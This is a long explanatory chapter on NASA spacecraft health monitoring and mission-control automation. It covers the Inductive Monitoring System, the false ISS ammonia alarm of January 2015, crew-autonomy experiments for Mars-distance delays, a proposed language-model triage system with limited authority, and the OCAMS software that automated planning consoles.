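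A model of many measurements can detect unexpected combinations, but it can easily miss a fault in just one of them. IMS detected the stuck actuator only after the team had reduced its training data to a single number, the gap between where the actuator should have been and where it was. Adding any other measurement made IMS miss the fault. A hypothetical example suggests why. If 30 measurements each normally stray 0.1 from the nearest box, the usual distance is √(30 × 0.1²), or about 0.55. If a fault moves one of them out to 0.5, the distance rises only to about 0.73. With that measurement alone, the distance would have risen from 0.1 to 0.5.

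To reduce false alarms, the team had also cut the list of measurements from 137 to 102, and then to the 33 that the shuttle and Ares I-X had in common. Each cut made the results cleaner but increased the number of faults the monitor could not detect. Martin and colleagues sensibly conclude that engineers should use tools like TEAMS for known failures and keep IMS for those nobody has modelled, although the simulations could not measure how well IMS performs on unmodelled failures.

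### What IMS flagged on the real rocket

IMS flagged three periods of odd behaviour in live data from the assembly building. The team traced the first to a test of the steering actuators. In recent shuttle tests, workers had pinned the actuators to the nozzle, which limited how far they could move. In this test the actuators were unpinned and moved further than any in the training data. The other anomalies, including a smaller number on the launch pad, also came from differences in how people operated the two rockets, not from failures.

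Calling these false alarms is a little harsh, because the program was meant to report differences from the past and it correctly did so. But a launch controller would still have had to stop and find out why. The monitored systems had no real failures before launch, so the trial gave no evidence about missed detections. The team could not have used the output for operational decisions anyway, because the prototype was uncertified.

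TEAMS also performed worse on Ares I-X than on the shuttle. After the team fixed early bugs in the software, it ran on all seven shuttle flights without a false alarm and caught every simulated failure. On Ares I-X it produced several false alarms, mostly because workers did some tests in a different order and the software could not correctly track which test was under way. Someone then had to stop the program, correct it by hand and restart it.

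A learned monitor has the same problem, because what is normal depends on what the equipment is doing. Low oil pressure is harmless for a few seconds after an aircraft engine starts but alarming at cruising altitude. When the developers later built monitors for fuelling the shuttle with hydrogen, they divided 30 past fuellings into as many as eight phases and built 40 models. Separate software selected the right models for each phase. This worked smoothly on live data during the first launch attempt of STS-134 in 2011, though that fuelling had no significant anomalies to detect. If the software picks the wrong phase, healthy equipment can look faulty. A fault can also look like a change of phase, since a leak, for example, might lower the pressure just as closing a valve would.

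### Retraining without learning the fault

A system's normal behavior also changes over the years. As the station gained modules, experiments and a larger crew, engineers reconfigured its cooling system, and its old telemetry no longer matched how it worked, so the developers regularly retrained the cooling models on new data. In Arizona, the team could not use the baseline from Houston because the habitat's data system had since changed, so they started again on site.

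Spirkovska and colleagues point out that the boxes are in data files, separate from the program, so a team can replace them after a mission without recertifying any code. This makes retraining easier, which matters if controllers would otherwise ignore the monitor because it is out of date. But the new boxes determine which faults the monitor will report, and unchanged code is no evidence that they are right. Certifying the code once would therefore not be enough for a monitor with authority.

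Retraining can also make the monitor treat a fault as normal. IMS is built on the assumption that all its training data are healthy, and it sizes its boxes to hold every point. If a bearing was already wearing out when the training data were recorded, its readings will score zero. Most archives contain some bad data, as Tech Briefs notes, and finding it by hand is slow and error-prone. In 2007 Iverson called access to clean data probably the team's main challenge. The developers have sometimes used another program, Orca, to find outliers first. Orca scores each point by its distance from its nearest neighbours, so it can pick out a few strange points within the training data. It would help less with months of gradual wear, in which every point has similar neighbours.

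Mission controllers suggested letting the program update its boxes continuously from live telemetry. Iverson and colleagues thought this feasible but saw that it could hide gradual decline, which the gyroscope controllers wanted to catch. If the program accepts any reading within 0.1 of a box and stretches the box to fit, a bearing whose temperature rises by 0.01 a day on the common scale would never trigger an alarm, even after 200 days, when it would be 2.0 above its starting point, or 10 °C in the earlier example. The developers suggested running a second copy with fixed boxes alongside the first, or stopping the updates after a set time. In the example, the fixed copy would show a distance of about 2.0 after 200 days.

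### When a measurement goes missing

Telemetry often has gaps. The team lost some measurements during both the Ares I-X and the STS-134 monitoring, and a distance in 13 dimensions can't be calculated if one of the 13 values is missing.

Iverson and colleagues considered four responses to missing measurements. The program can fill the gap with the last good value or an average, but either may not fit the system's current state, and the average may be a value the system can never produce. It can discard the whole reading, which leaves the equipment unmonitored until the signal returns. Engineers can train a separate model for every possible set of missing measurements, but 13 measurements would require 8,190 such models.

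They chose the fourth, which is to ignore the missing dimension. In the invented example, if the temperature sensor drops out, each box shrinks to a range of currents. The program can do this almost instantly, and in tests it performed about as well as models trained specially for the missing dimension.

Leaving missing measurements out of the distance cannot create extra false alarms if the threshold stays the same. The distance to a box is the square root of a sum of squares, so removing a term cannot increase it. That holds for every box, so the distance to the nearest one cannot increase either. However, more faults will be missed. The wheel drawing 1.5 A with its bearing at 24 °C had a score of 1.4, all from temperature. Without the temperature, the score is zero because the current is within the light-load range. A controller should therefore trust a zero less when some measurements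 are missing, and needs a display that shows when they are.

### Orion and the newer tools

By 2012, NASA had applied IMS to a dozen programs in mission control. In December 2014, IMS monitored the electrical systems of the Orion capsule on its uncrewed first test flight. NASA also used it on the instrument that checks the station's drinking water and was building it into the launch control systems at Kennedy Space Center.

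It is unclear whether station controllers still use the software in 2026. A US government catalogue entry, *Inductive Monitoring System (IMS)*, was updated in August 2025, and in 2022 NASA was looking for companies to license the add-on. The software therefore remained available, but this does not show that controllers were using it. Learned monitors also did not routinely take over the station's life support system. Moddemann, Steude and colleagues were developing one, described in *Automated Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis of the Environmental Control System*, because people still monitored its data through laborious manual work.

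Lockheed Martin has used a different tool, on a far larger scale, for the Orion capsule, which it builds. Its telemetry software, T-TAURI, includes a program from the Japanese company NEC that learns how measurements relate to one another and looks for inconsistencies. The program took four hours to build a model of normal operation from ground-test data covering nearly 150,000 sensors, according to Lockheed Martin's *Swiftly gaining holistic views of space systems with AI* (2022). The company says the model contains over 22 billion "logical relationships".

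That figure is probably the number of sensor pairs the software considered, rather than the number of meaningful connections it found in the spacecraft. Pairing each of 150,000 sensors with every other, in both directions, gives about 22.5 billion pairs. Having so many pairs also makes false alarms harder to control. If the software tested every pair and only one in a billion looked wrong by chance, each pass through the data would still produce about 22 false alarms.

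Lockheed Martin's figures cover speed and size but not the rate of missed detections or false alarms, so nobody can use them to compare the tool with IMS. The company intended the model to check later tests against earlier ones, when engineers have time to investigate an oddity before anyone flies. It still only aimed to use the model on crewed missions when Lockheed Martin (2021) announced its agreement with NEC. The licence it signed the following year ran through 2024.

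## The false ammonia alarm of 2015 and crews beyond the reach of live help

The learned monitor on the station consoles could only advise, but some of the station's emergency alarms, which are conventional programs, act on the vehicle before anyone has looked at the data. On 14 January 2015, one of these alarms falsely indicated an ammonia leak and stopped the ventilation between the station's modules. People on the ground needed most of the day to rule out the leak, and a crew on the way to Mars would have to do much of that work alone.

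### What set off the alarm

Water carries heat away from the equipment inside the station, and ammonia carries it on to the radiators outside. Only a thin barrier separates the two fluids in the heat exchangers on the outer walls of the modules. Designers kept ammonia out of the cabin because even a small amount can kill. But the ammonia is at high pressure, so if the barrier broke, it could enter the water loop, burst it and escape into the cabin air.

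Each water loop has an accumulator, a tank that absorbs changes in fluid volume. Its level drops suddenly when water leaks out and rises suddenly when another fluid leaks in. NASA's *Day in the Life* (2018) explains that, with this plumbing, the other fluid could only be ammonia. The station's software therefore treats a rapid pressure change and a rising fluid level as signs of a ruptured heat exchanger. According to Chen, Walker and Williams (2025), in *Enhancing Future Commercial Space Stations*, this is the station's only automatic emergency alarm for a toxic substance. Someone has to press a button to raise the alarm for any other toxic spill.

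### The events of 14 January

The alarm appeared in mission control at 2:49 a.m. Houston time, during the crew's working day, according to NASA's *New Book Offers Inside Look at Station Flight Controllers*. Its text, "TOXIC ATMOSPHERE Node 2 LTL IFHX NH3 Leak Detected", meant ammonia in a heat exchanger of the low-temperature water loop in Node 2, a module at the front of the station. The reported level in that loop's accumulator had jumped 15 percentage points to 55%, and the pressure had risen about 5 kPa, according to Harding (2015), in *ISS returning to normal following false ammonia leak alert*.

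The station's software immediately turned off the fans and closed the vents between modules. Three astronauts put on masks, joined three cosmonauts in the Russian segment, which has no ammonia systems, and closed the hatch behind them. They tested the air there and found no ammonia. Meanwhile, controllers shut down the suspect water loop, bypassed its heat exchanger and stopped the pump in one of the two external ammonia loops. The station lost half its cooling, so they also had to turn off equipment in several modules.

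Controllers then looked for other signs of a leak. In a fast leak, the accumulator should soon have filled completely and the loop should have burst, raising the cabin pressure. In a slow leak, the level should have risen gradually. The jump to 55% fitted neither pattern well, but controllers could not see what the level did next because the measurement disappeared two seconds after the alarm, when three circuit cards in the computer that relayed it failed their self-tests.

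When the cabin pressure did not rise, controllers let the astronauts back into the American segment. Then the pressure rose slightly, and they sent the crew out again. "It looked like a no-kidding pressure increase," the station's programme manager, Mike Suffredini, said later that day, in CBS News' *Computer glitch briefly triggers fears of ISS ammonia leak* (2015). The astronauts had tested the air during their short return and found no ammonia.

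The pressure rise had probably come from the response to the alarm. Controllers had expected a real leak to raise the cabin pressure, but so could stopping the ventilation, turning off equipment and breathing from masks. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that controllers put the chance of a leak at 10% before the pressure rose, and that a real leak would raise it 90% of the time. The chance of a leak after the rise depends on how often the pressure would rise without one:

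- if 5% of the time: (0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 67%
- if 80% of the time: (0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 11%

The rise is alarming in the first case but almost worthless as evidence in the second. Controllers had to work out which case they were in while the crew waited behind a hatch.

A direct measurement would have settled the matter, but the only instrument that could have sent one from the American segment was unplugged in the Japanese laboratory. Controllers instead restarted the water pump to get pressure readings from the loop. They also restarted the faulty computer, which brought back the missing measurement and showed that the accumulator was at its normal level.

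At about 2:06 p.m., the crew went back in wearing masks, tested the air and again found no ammonia, according to NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2015). That was about 11 hours after the alarm, although the flight directors' account gives the wait as nine hours.

### Why the crew was right to leave

Thomas Uhlig, a flight director for the European laboratory, wrote for the European Space Agency (ESA) that there were doubts about the alarm from the start. That morning, a NASA spokesman said that no data suggested a real leak, but that controllers had isolated the crew "out of an abundance of caution", SpaceNews reported.

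The caution made sense because a mistaken retreat would do so little harm. As with the shuttle's redline switch, the risk of obeying a false alarm has to be weighed against the risk of ignoring a real one. Suppose that staying through a real leak had a 50% chance of killing someone and the retreat itself had a 1 in 10,000 chance. The crew should then leave whenever the chance of a real leak is above 1 in 5,000. These figures are invented, but the retreat would have to be far more dangerous to change the conclusion. Jenny Howard could reasonably inhibit a protection during STS-51-F because obeying a false alarm would have meant losing another engine, whereas the station crew lost a day's work. The crew were also lucky with the timing. Uhlig notes that they had been about to start experiments with live fruit flies, which would have failed if left alone.

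NASA's plan for a real leak also depended on getting away from the ammonia quickly. If the crew measured more than 1,000 parts per million in the Russian segment, they would have to move into their Soyuz capsules. If the air in a capsule contained about 1,200 parts per million or more, they would not have enough filters to clean it and would have to return to Earth.

Frequent false alarms could still make people less willing to respond. Chen and colleagues write that faulty sensors or data routing set off the ammonia response on several occasions. The automatic fire response activated at least 20 times in six years, every time falsely. One emergency response can also trigger another. During preparations for a spacewalk, with the airlock at reduced pressure, the software responded to a sudden loss of air that hadn't happened. It let air rush into the airlock, stirring up dust that set off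 the smoke detectors.

Smoke alarms on the American side already require three readings in a row above the limit. A similar delay might have prevented the ammonia alarm, because the computer failed its self-test only two seconds later. If the software had waited a few seconds and then ignored readings from the failed card, the crew might not have had to leave. But the software would then need another way to detect a leak while the card was out of service.

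### What people on the ground added

The alarm depended on the fluid level and pressure in one water loop. Controllers could compare these with the cabin pressure, the state of the computer and the air samples. They knew what a leak should look like over the following minutes, and they could restart equipment to find out more. They also called in experts to study the data while they kept the station running.

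The team had no procedure for recognising the actual fault. According to NASA, they had not anticipated the failure behind the false reading and had not considered it credible or likely. Their training had included related problems. In a simulation in April 2013, instructors failed a computer in another module, which cut off nearly all the data on that module's cooling loop. The controller responsible for life support warned that the team could no longer detect a leak of ammonia or water. The less experienced controllers were slow to see how much this mattered, so the lead instructor decided to reinforce the lesson.

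Much of the early response did not need ground controllers, because software closed the vents and the crew had memorised the retreat procedure. Controllers helped most in deciding whether the alarm was real and when the crew could safely return.

### When an answer takes 45 minutes

A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and between about three and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on the planet's distance. At the longest distance, a crew at Mars would wait about 45 minutes for an answer, even if someone on Earth replied at once. They could complete about 15 such exchanges in 11 hours, the length of the ammonia alarm. The station's portable breathing masks hold about seven minutes of oxygen, so a crew relying on them would have to reach safety and find another air supply long before the first advice arrived.

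In May and June 2012, NASA used a mock-up of a deep-space habitat in Houston to test how shorter delays affect a crew and its control team, as Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues describe in *Autonomous Mission Operations*. Experienced astronauts and flight controllers took part. Each crew of four worked through a two-hour schedule, supported by eight console positions. The delay was 1.2 or 5 seconds, 50 seconds, or 300 seconds each way. Some sessions went smoothly, while others included equipment failures or a medical emergency.

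The teams first worked much as station teams did at the time, talking over voice channels and following procedures in static documents. They then repeated the sessions with text messages, procedures that showed everyone which step the crew had reached, and software that diagnosed faults and recommended a response. Text helps when the delay is long because people can reread a message instead of asking the sender to repeat it.

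Workload generally rose with the delay for both the crew and the controllers, but the new tools reduced it and made coordination easier. As the delay increased from 50 to 300 seconds, the crew's workload rose with the old methods but stayed level or fell with the new ones. These results are encouraging, but the crew always used the old methods first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The longest delay was also less than a quarter of the 22 minutes that a Mars crew could face.

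### Station crews manage their own equipment

NASA next had astronauts on the station manage two systems that controllers normally watched over, an analyser that checks the crew's drinking water for organic carbon and 23 laptops that the crew used for schedules, procedures and email. Frank, Iverson and colleagues describe this seven-month experiment, which was under way by late January 2015, in *Demonstrating Autonomous Mission Operations Onboard the International Space Station*.

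Each week, the crew recommended which tests and maintenance the analyser would need two weeks later. After a water test, they judged whether the machine had worked properly and whether the carbon level fitted the recent trend. If they had a question, they consulted the software before calling the ground. The software combined several tools:

- a scheduler that tracked when each task was due
- the Inductive Monitoring System (IMS), with the add-on that interprets its scores
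- a diagnosis program called HyDE, which used a model of the machine's parts and the ways they could fail
- limit checks for the laptops, such as a processor hotter than 80 °C
- diagrams, plots, reference pages and short training videos

One water test takes about three hours and passes through 22 processing states. The developers trained a separate IMS model for each state on data from 46 earlier tests.

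The first time the crew used the software to judge a test on a bag of water, the machine stopped because the bag was too empty. The crew member found the cause and called down the correct next step, without the long exchange that this failure had caused before. "I looked at the bag, and sure enough the bag was empty," one astronaut said afterwards. A distant crew would need this kind of help, where the software points to something a person can check.

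The crews used the software in 22 sessions and judged the analyser's performance 15 times, 14 of them correctly. However, the analyser had worked normally in 11 of the 15 cases, so someone who always answered "normal" would have been right 11 times. The crews recognised three of the four abnormal cases. Four cases are too few to measure how often crews would miss a fault, because the result is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

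The software's scores need the same caution. IMS agreed with the experts on 52 of 59 tests, or 88%. The experts considered seven tests abnormal, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would also have scored 88%. IMS was more useful than that because it flagged five of the seven. It also raised five false alarms, so half its alarms were real. Only 3.5% of the alarms from the invented monitor at the start were real, but it was looking for faults far rarer than the abnormal tests here, which made up about one in eight.

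HyDE detected all four faults in the analyser without a false alarm, but identified the right cause for only two. Frank and colleagues report a diagnosis score of 96%, which includes the 55 tests with nothing to diagnose. In one error, a faulty container of chemical buffer had disrupted the test, a fault missing from the model because the developers had never envisioned it. HyDE diagnosed an empty sample bag, although that test had drawn its water through a hose. The software and the crew both recommended checking for water leaks. In the other error, a failure elsewhere had made the cabin hot, and HyDE diagnosed a fault in the analyser's chiller.

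A model built in advance would probably have had the same trouble with the ammonia alarm, because NASA had not thought its cause credible. In the experiment, the experts on the ground could still find the right answer, but a crew near Mars that followed the same wrong recommendation might not hear of the mistake for 45 minutes.

Frank and colleagues overstate the experiment when they call it "a complete test of crew autonomy". The two systems together had 183 data items and 277 possible faults, compared with about 170,000 data items and 13,000 faults for the whole station. The crews spent at most ten minutes a week on them. Controllers still made the official schedule for the analyser and sent it up every day, and two of the scheduler's three errors happened because the schedule on board was missing or out of date. The crews made little use of the laptop alerts, and nobody had a reliable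 way to tell which were right.

Processing on board also sometimes took up to six times as long as in tests on the ground copies of the equipment, which exposed a bug in the code for stopping slow programs. The team could have retrained IMS during the experiment to reduce its false alarms, but changing the software on the station took too much work.

Later tests covered more faults. Frank (2019) reports in *Artificial Intelligence* that NASA ran a diagnosis program on data from the Orion capsule's 2014 test flight. The program was set up to recognise about 3,500 failures from about 2,500 telemetry items. Flight controllers thought it would help them respond faster if they had enough training. Such numbers show how much a model covers, but are little help in judging how it handles a failure that nobody put into it.

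### Trust in a scheduling tool

A crew that works without live help must also decide how far to trust its software. *The Role of Trust and Usability in Enabling Spaceflight Crew Autonomy* (Marquez, Sullivan and Karasinski, 2022) reports an experiment on this with Playbook, a NASA tool that would let astronauts plan their own day. The user drags activities onto a timeline, and Playbook marks in red any that break a rule.

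The researchers trained 31 remote participants, most of whom had little planning experience. One group placed 24 activities on a nearly empty schedule. The other group received a schedule that already held most of the same activities and had to rearrange it to fit the most important ones. Everyone completed nine trials and had to make sure that no activity broke a rule. Participants rated their workload after each trial and, at the end, filled in questionnaires on how much they trusted Playbook and how usable they found it.

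Trust averaged 5.94 on a seven-point scale and was practically the same in both groups. Its correlation with usability ratings was 0.69 for attractiveness, 0.67 for dependability, 0.64 for efficiency and 0.41 for how easy Playbook was to understand, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Trust did not correlate significantly with workload, planning experience, confidence with technology or a general tendency to trust automation.

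With so few people, a correlation had to exceed about 0.37 to be statistically significant, so a general tendency to trust may have mattered more than the experiment could detect. The link between trust and usability is clearer, but its cause is uncertain. The same people rated both after the same trials, and anyone who enjoyed using Playbook may have rated it highly on everything. Asking whether a tool is dependable is also close to asking whether people trust it.

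Playbook worked reliably throughout, so high trust was justified, but the experiment could not show whether people would notice if the tool became unreliable. Marquez and colleagues recommend making such software easier to use, partly because this promotes trust. Ease of use is a good aim in itself, but if it raises trust regardless of reliability, it could make a faulty tool more dangerous. To test whether people's trust in Playbook matches its reliability, researchers would have to introduce errors, for instance by leaving some violations unmarked.

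### A triage system built around the ammonia alarm

Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher (2026), researchers from NASA's Ames Research Center and elsewhere, propose a system to help a distant crew investigate an uncertain alarm. Their paper, *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage*, uses the 2015 alarm as its main example but sets it on a spacecraft on its way to Mars. Triage here means deciding what to do while the cause is still unknown.

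The central program, called the orchestrator, uses a language model to talk with the crew and to choose which question to pursue next. Unlike assistants for controllers on the ground, it has to work without quick help from Earth. Separate programs hold the official record of the incident, rank the possible causes, check permissions and carry out commands. The orchestrator cannot change that record, decide how likely a cause is or declare the problem solved.

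The design separates what Lopez-Francos and colleagues call epistemic actions, which gather information, from operational actions, which change the spacecraft or commit the crew to something serious. The orchestrator can choose epistemic actions only from a fixed list, and a separate safety layer checks each request. Operational actions run through conventional software that does the same thing every time, and they normally need the crew's approval.

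| Action | Example | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent protection | Closing the vents | People approve it before the flight, and software then acts at once |
| Gathering evidence | Sending a robot to take a reading | The safety layer, with the crew's confirmation where the rules require it |
| Changing the spacecraft | Restarting a computer | The crew |
| Changing the spacecraft with nobody aboard | A reversible change within known limits | People approve it in advance |
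| Returning to normal | Reopening the module | The crew, after an independent air measurement |

People on Earth can review the record and send advice whenever the link allows.

In the ammonia example, software closes the vents and the crew moves to a safe area. The orchestrator prompts the crew to report whether anyone noticed irritation, haze, droplets or a strange noise before leaving. The diagnosis program then ranks three explanations: a real leak, a false reading, and some other fault in the cooling system. If nobody noticed anything, a leak becomes less likely, but the crew stays isolated.

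A small flying robot in the closed module then goes to the heat exchanger with cameras and an ammonia sensor. Such a robot could have done the job of the unplugged monitor in 2015 if it had been charged and in the right module. If it finds no ammonia and other data point to a faulty computer, a false reading becomes the most likely explanation. The crew approves a restart of the computer, and the suspicious reading clears. They still need an independent measurement of the air before they go back.

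This last check is sensible. Suppose the chance of a leak is 10% before the robot sets out, and its sensor would detect 90% of real leaks. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1.1%. By the invented figures used earlier, leaving was worthwhile if the chance of a leak was above 1 in 5,000, so the crew should stay out. With the fans off, ammonia might also collect in a part of the module that the robot had not visited. The record therefore distinguishes a reading of no ammonia from a failed or missing reading.

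Gathering evidence and acting are harder to separate than the table suggests. In 2015, controllers restarted a pump to get its pressure readings, and restarting the computer both tested their explanation and removed the fault. Each step gathered evidence by changing the station. The proposed rules would require the crew to approve both steps, which is safer, but tired people in masks may then have to judge a technical request from software that has more information about the equipment than they do.

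The researchers built a prototype and ran the full ammonia scenario. A small desktop robot spoke with the crew, and a wheeled robot stood in for the flying one. The wheeled robot found its own way to a mock-up of the heat exchanger and took a picture. The language models ran on a local computer, so the conversation did not depend on a distant data centre. The system refused to let a person enter the closed area and waited for approval before the restart.

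The spacecraft data, the ammonia reading and the computer that the system restarted were all simulated. The demonstration showed that the parts could work together and that the limits on authority held in that run. It did not measure whether a crew would reach the right answer more often or sooner than with ordinary displays, which Lopez-Francos and colleagues leave to future studies.

The scenario also left out the most misleading evidence of 2015, the rise in cabin pressure that the response to the alarm had probably caused. In the demonstration, each new observation made a real leak look less likely. A system that always ended by diagnosing a computer fault would therefore have passed, so a useful trial would include some real leaks among the false alarms. Lopez-Francos and colleagues plan to test missing, delayed and conflicting evidence, possibly with crews living in a mock Mars habitat.

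## Houston's use of software to remove planning support consoles

NASA also had a financial reason to automate mission control. In 2007, mission operations managers in Houston challenged each of their divisions to help cut operating costs by 30% by 2012, according to *ISS Operations Cost Reductions through Automation of Real-Time Planning Tasks*, by Hall, Clancey and colleagues. The branch that plans the crew's time looked for labour-intensive jobs that were mostly administrative. It picked two support positions, both staffed around the clock, and set out to automate enough of each that NASA could stop staffing it.

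### Two jobs full of copying

One position, RPE (real-time planning engineer) Support, prepared messages for the crew, including a daily summary, new and changed procedures, and notes on upcoming spacewalks. Planners had sent over 60,000 messages to the station and the shuttle since 2000, or roughly 15 a day. The specialists who supplied the content used more than 70 formats, including badly written sticky notes. The person at the console could understand nearly all of them, so the specialists had never had to agree on a standard.

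The flight control team also approved the supplier's text for each message, then reviewed it again after RPE Support copied it into a standard template.

The other position was the OCA officer, named after the orbital communications adapter, which carries computer files to and from the station. The files include schedules, photographs, medical data, crew email and news. After each transfer, the officer had to repeat many of the changes on a set of laptops in Houston that duplicates the station's laptop network, a task called mirroring. Controllers use the duplicate to investigate problems without disturbing the real network. The computers involved were on separate networks with different levels of security, so the officer carried files between them on a USB stick. The officer then checked that the files had copied correctly, delivered files to whoever needed them, and wrote everything down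 for the next shift.

### From watching officers to working software

NASA's Ames Research Center built the file-transfer software, the OCA Mirroring System (OCAMS), together with the officers. Sierhuis, Clancey and colleagues, in *NASA's OCA Mirroring System*, describe the work, which went roughly as follows:

1. Computer scientists and ethnographers, who study people by observing them in their normal surroundings, watched the officers at their consoles. They recorded what officers really did, including things that the written procedures left out.
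2. They built a simulation in which a simulated officer did the same work, down to carrying the USB stick. They ran it on the records of 3,843 files that had gone to or from the station in November 2006, and real officers checked the resulting timelines.
3. They designed a set of software agents and added them to the simulation, to see how the officer's work would change. An agent here is a program with its own task and its own rules for carrying it out. It has nothing to do with language models.
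4. They took the agents out of the simulation and turned them into working software.

The first two steps took six months and the third took three months. The last step took three developers only a month because the main agents already existed. The developers mostly had to add secure communications, crash recovery, and links to the officers' Word and Excel files.

The first version had nine agents. One read the log of files sent and received. Another used each file's name and location to decide whether to mirror it, and the officer could accept or change that decision on a screen. The remaining agents copied the files, watched for errors and wrote the shift log.

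Watching the officers first was worthwhile because the simulation showed that writing the log and verifying the copies took more of their time than any other part of mirroring. A program that only copied files would have saved much less time.

The rules for handling files were also more complicated than they looked. *Workflow Agents vs. Expert Systems* (Clancey, Sierhuis and Seah, 2008) reduces them to four principles, such as mirroring and archiving operational data but not private data. But the officers handled 31 types of file, and the developers needed 11 categories for them. Three categories covered only 12 of the 31 types, and most of the others were exceptions. The officers' manual gave a separate procedure for each type.

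### The forecast and the first five months

The simulations predicted that mirroring would fall from 6.7% of an officer's shift to 0.4%, or from about 36 minutes to about two in a nine-hour shift.

Between late June and the start of December 2008, OCAMS processed 128,311 files and mirrored 19,711 of them. About 14% of the mirrored files had a problem that the officer had to deal with, which works out at about 17 files a day. Sierhuis and colleagues used this figure to estimate the time saved. They assumed that the forecast was otherwise right and that a problem file took as long as mirroring a file by hand. They also rounded the original workload down to 6% of a shift:

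- time still spent on mirroring: 0.4% + (14% × 6%) ≈ 1.24% of a shift
- time saved: 1 − (1.24 ÷ 6) ≈ 79%

The forecast saving was 93%. The 79% is inferred from a count of errors, and measuring the officers' time could have given a different figure. Rounding hardly affects it, since starting from 6.7% gives a saving of 80%. The assumption about problem files matters more. If each one took twice as long as mirroring by hand, because the officer first had to find out what had gone wrong, the saving would be only about 65%.

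The count came from OCAMS itself, so it probably covers only the problems that the software detected or an officer noticed. If the software wrongly left out a file and the officer accepted the omission, nothing would have marked it as an error.

Even a perfect result would not have saved any money yet, because freeing half an hour per shift still left someone at the console. Sierhuis and colleagues acknowledge that the project would bring only costs until OCAMS had taken over the officer's whole job, so the developers had to continue.

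### Four releases in three years

| Release | In use from | Work the software took over | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | July 2008 | Mirroring files and logging the results | Selected the files and could override each decision |
| 2.0 | March 2009 | Archiving and deleting files | Edited the software's rules |
| 3.0 | September 2009 | Delivering files and notifying the people who had asked for them | Ran the transfers to and from the station |
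| 4.0 | Summer 2011 | Most of the transfers themselves | Approved each request |

Before the first release, the developers spent six months presenting their design to engineering boards, mainly because OCAMS would link three networks that NASA had kept apart. The software first ran on a separate machine because, according to Hall and colleagues, the officers' own computers were too old to run it. This arrangement also let the team disconnect OCAMS if they suspected it was causing problems, and it reassured security staff and managers who doubted that automation belonged in mission control.

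Within a few weeks, all the officers were using OCAMS for mirroring. This is weak evidence that it was reliable, since they had found mirroring annoying and were glad to be rid of it. They also kept using it when about one mirrored file in seven needed their help. That was sensible, because OCAMS reported the errors it detected and the officer could always do the job by hand. In Lee and See's terms, relying on software with a high error rate can still be well calibrated if its errors are easy to see and fix.

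The rule editor in the second release let officers change how OCAMS handled a type of file without asking a programmer. Hall and colleagues think the system would probably have become unusable without the editor, because the developers would have had to make every change. But it also let officers introduce mistakes. The 2008 design still required a flight controller to approve rule changes, and Clancey and colleagues thought NASA should consider automating that check only after people understood and accepted the software.

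By the third release, OCAMS had automated 80–90% of the officers' tasks on the ground. In 2011 it examined about 9,900 files a week, though it did not need to act on all of them.

The fourth release could send files to the station. A flight controller requested a transfer by filling in a template, and OCAMS compared the request with a library of procedures. Each procedure listed the permitted operations, folders and file names, who could make the request, and who had to approve it. Once the flight director and any other required controllers had approved the request, OCAMS transferred the files automatically.

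A fixed list of permitted operations is a good precaution for software of this kind. Clancey and colleagues recall an old joke that one of the first file-handling agents, if told to move a directory as efficiently as possible, might start by deleting all the files.

Releasing the software in stages gave people time to get used to it and limited the harm that each new version could do. It was less useful for proving that the software was reliable, because each release did something new. A year of copying files correctly between computers in Houston is little evidence that the same system can safely change files on the station.

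### The message software that lost text

The project to automate crew messages began in 2009 and went less smoothly. Suppliers were to write their own messages with a tool called the Message Wizard, which would prompt them for the necessary information and apply the standard format. The flight control team would then review the finished message once, and OCAMS would queue it for sending. Some controllers and suppliers suspected that the planners were just handing their work to everyone else, but the project team believed that both sides would have less work.

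Most messages were Word documents, but Microsoft's licence terms ruled out running Word on a central server for the message system's thousands of users. The team therefore bought a commercial product that imitated Word, tested it thoroughly and put it into service.

The crew and flight controllers soon noticed that some messages were formatted incorrectly and, in rare cases, were missing parts of their content. The faults were intermittent and the vendor could not fix them quickly enough, so the team went back to the old process. About six months after the first release, the team released a replacement that used the copy of Word on each person's computer.

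A rare fault could survive thorough testing. Suppose one message in 200 lost some text. A test of 200 messages would have about a 37% chance of missing the fault, but in service, at 15 messages a day, it would appear about once every two weeks.

The simpler review may also have made the fault harder to catch. In the two old reviews, reviewers saw each text before and after someone put it into the template, so they had a chance to notice a missing paragraph. Under the new process they saw only the formatted message, where a missing paragraph may leave no visible gap. Hall and colleagues call the old reviews inefficient, and most of the time they surely were.

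The team could go back to the old process because some planners still knew how to do it. That would have been much harder a few years after NASA stopped staffing the position.

### Which positions NASA removed

NASA eliminated one of its round-the-clock station positions in 2010. It was evidently RPE Support, since Hall and colleagues reported in 2011 that the planning branch no longer scheduled anyone for it. The branch still wrote some of the messages itself. NASA planned to eliminate the OCA officer's position in 2012 and give any remaining tasks to other planners on console or to staff in the office.

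Whether it met that date is unclear. Smith and Korsmeyer report in *Intelligent Systems Technologies for Ops* that OCAMS had saved enough time "to enable merging this console position", but they don't say when the merger took place. *Exploration Technologies for Operations*, a later update by Smith, Korsmeyer and colleagues, repeats the phrase and adds that the developers finished the project in 2013 and that the software was still in heavy use around the clock. But it also describes OCA officers as still using the software in the back room, so the job had not obviously disappeared. The lead planner whom both positions supported kept a console, which NASA describes in a podcast about the station's control room.

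The branch's third project dealt with changes to the crew's schedule. Planners typically typed 20 to 30 approved changes a day into two separate scheduling programs. The developers gave every activity a unique identifier so that the programs could match their data, and planners could then apply many changes by pressing a button. NASA expected this to remove a day-shift position in long-range planning by 2014. The new process eliminated most retyping errors. Hall and colleagues write that it eliminated the chances for human error, but that is an overstatement, because people can still approve a bad change, which the software will then copy into both schedules.

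Hall and colleagues estimate the savings from all three projects at $8–10 million through 2020, or at most about $1 million a year. They consider this conservative but admit that the savings are hard to calculate, because the calculation has to include the cost of building and maintaining the software. They do not say how much these savings contributed to the 30% target. NASA also made cuts in that period by merging core positions as the station matured.

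Smith and Korsmeyer insist that such tools are "not about replacing 'man with a machine'" but about helping flight controllers do a better job. That description fits the scheduling tools, which gave planners more time to improve the plan, but it is hard to reconcile with the other two projects, whose stated aim was to remove a person from the console.

### Would the same approach work for safety-critical tasks?

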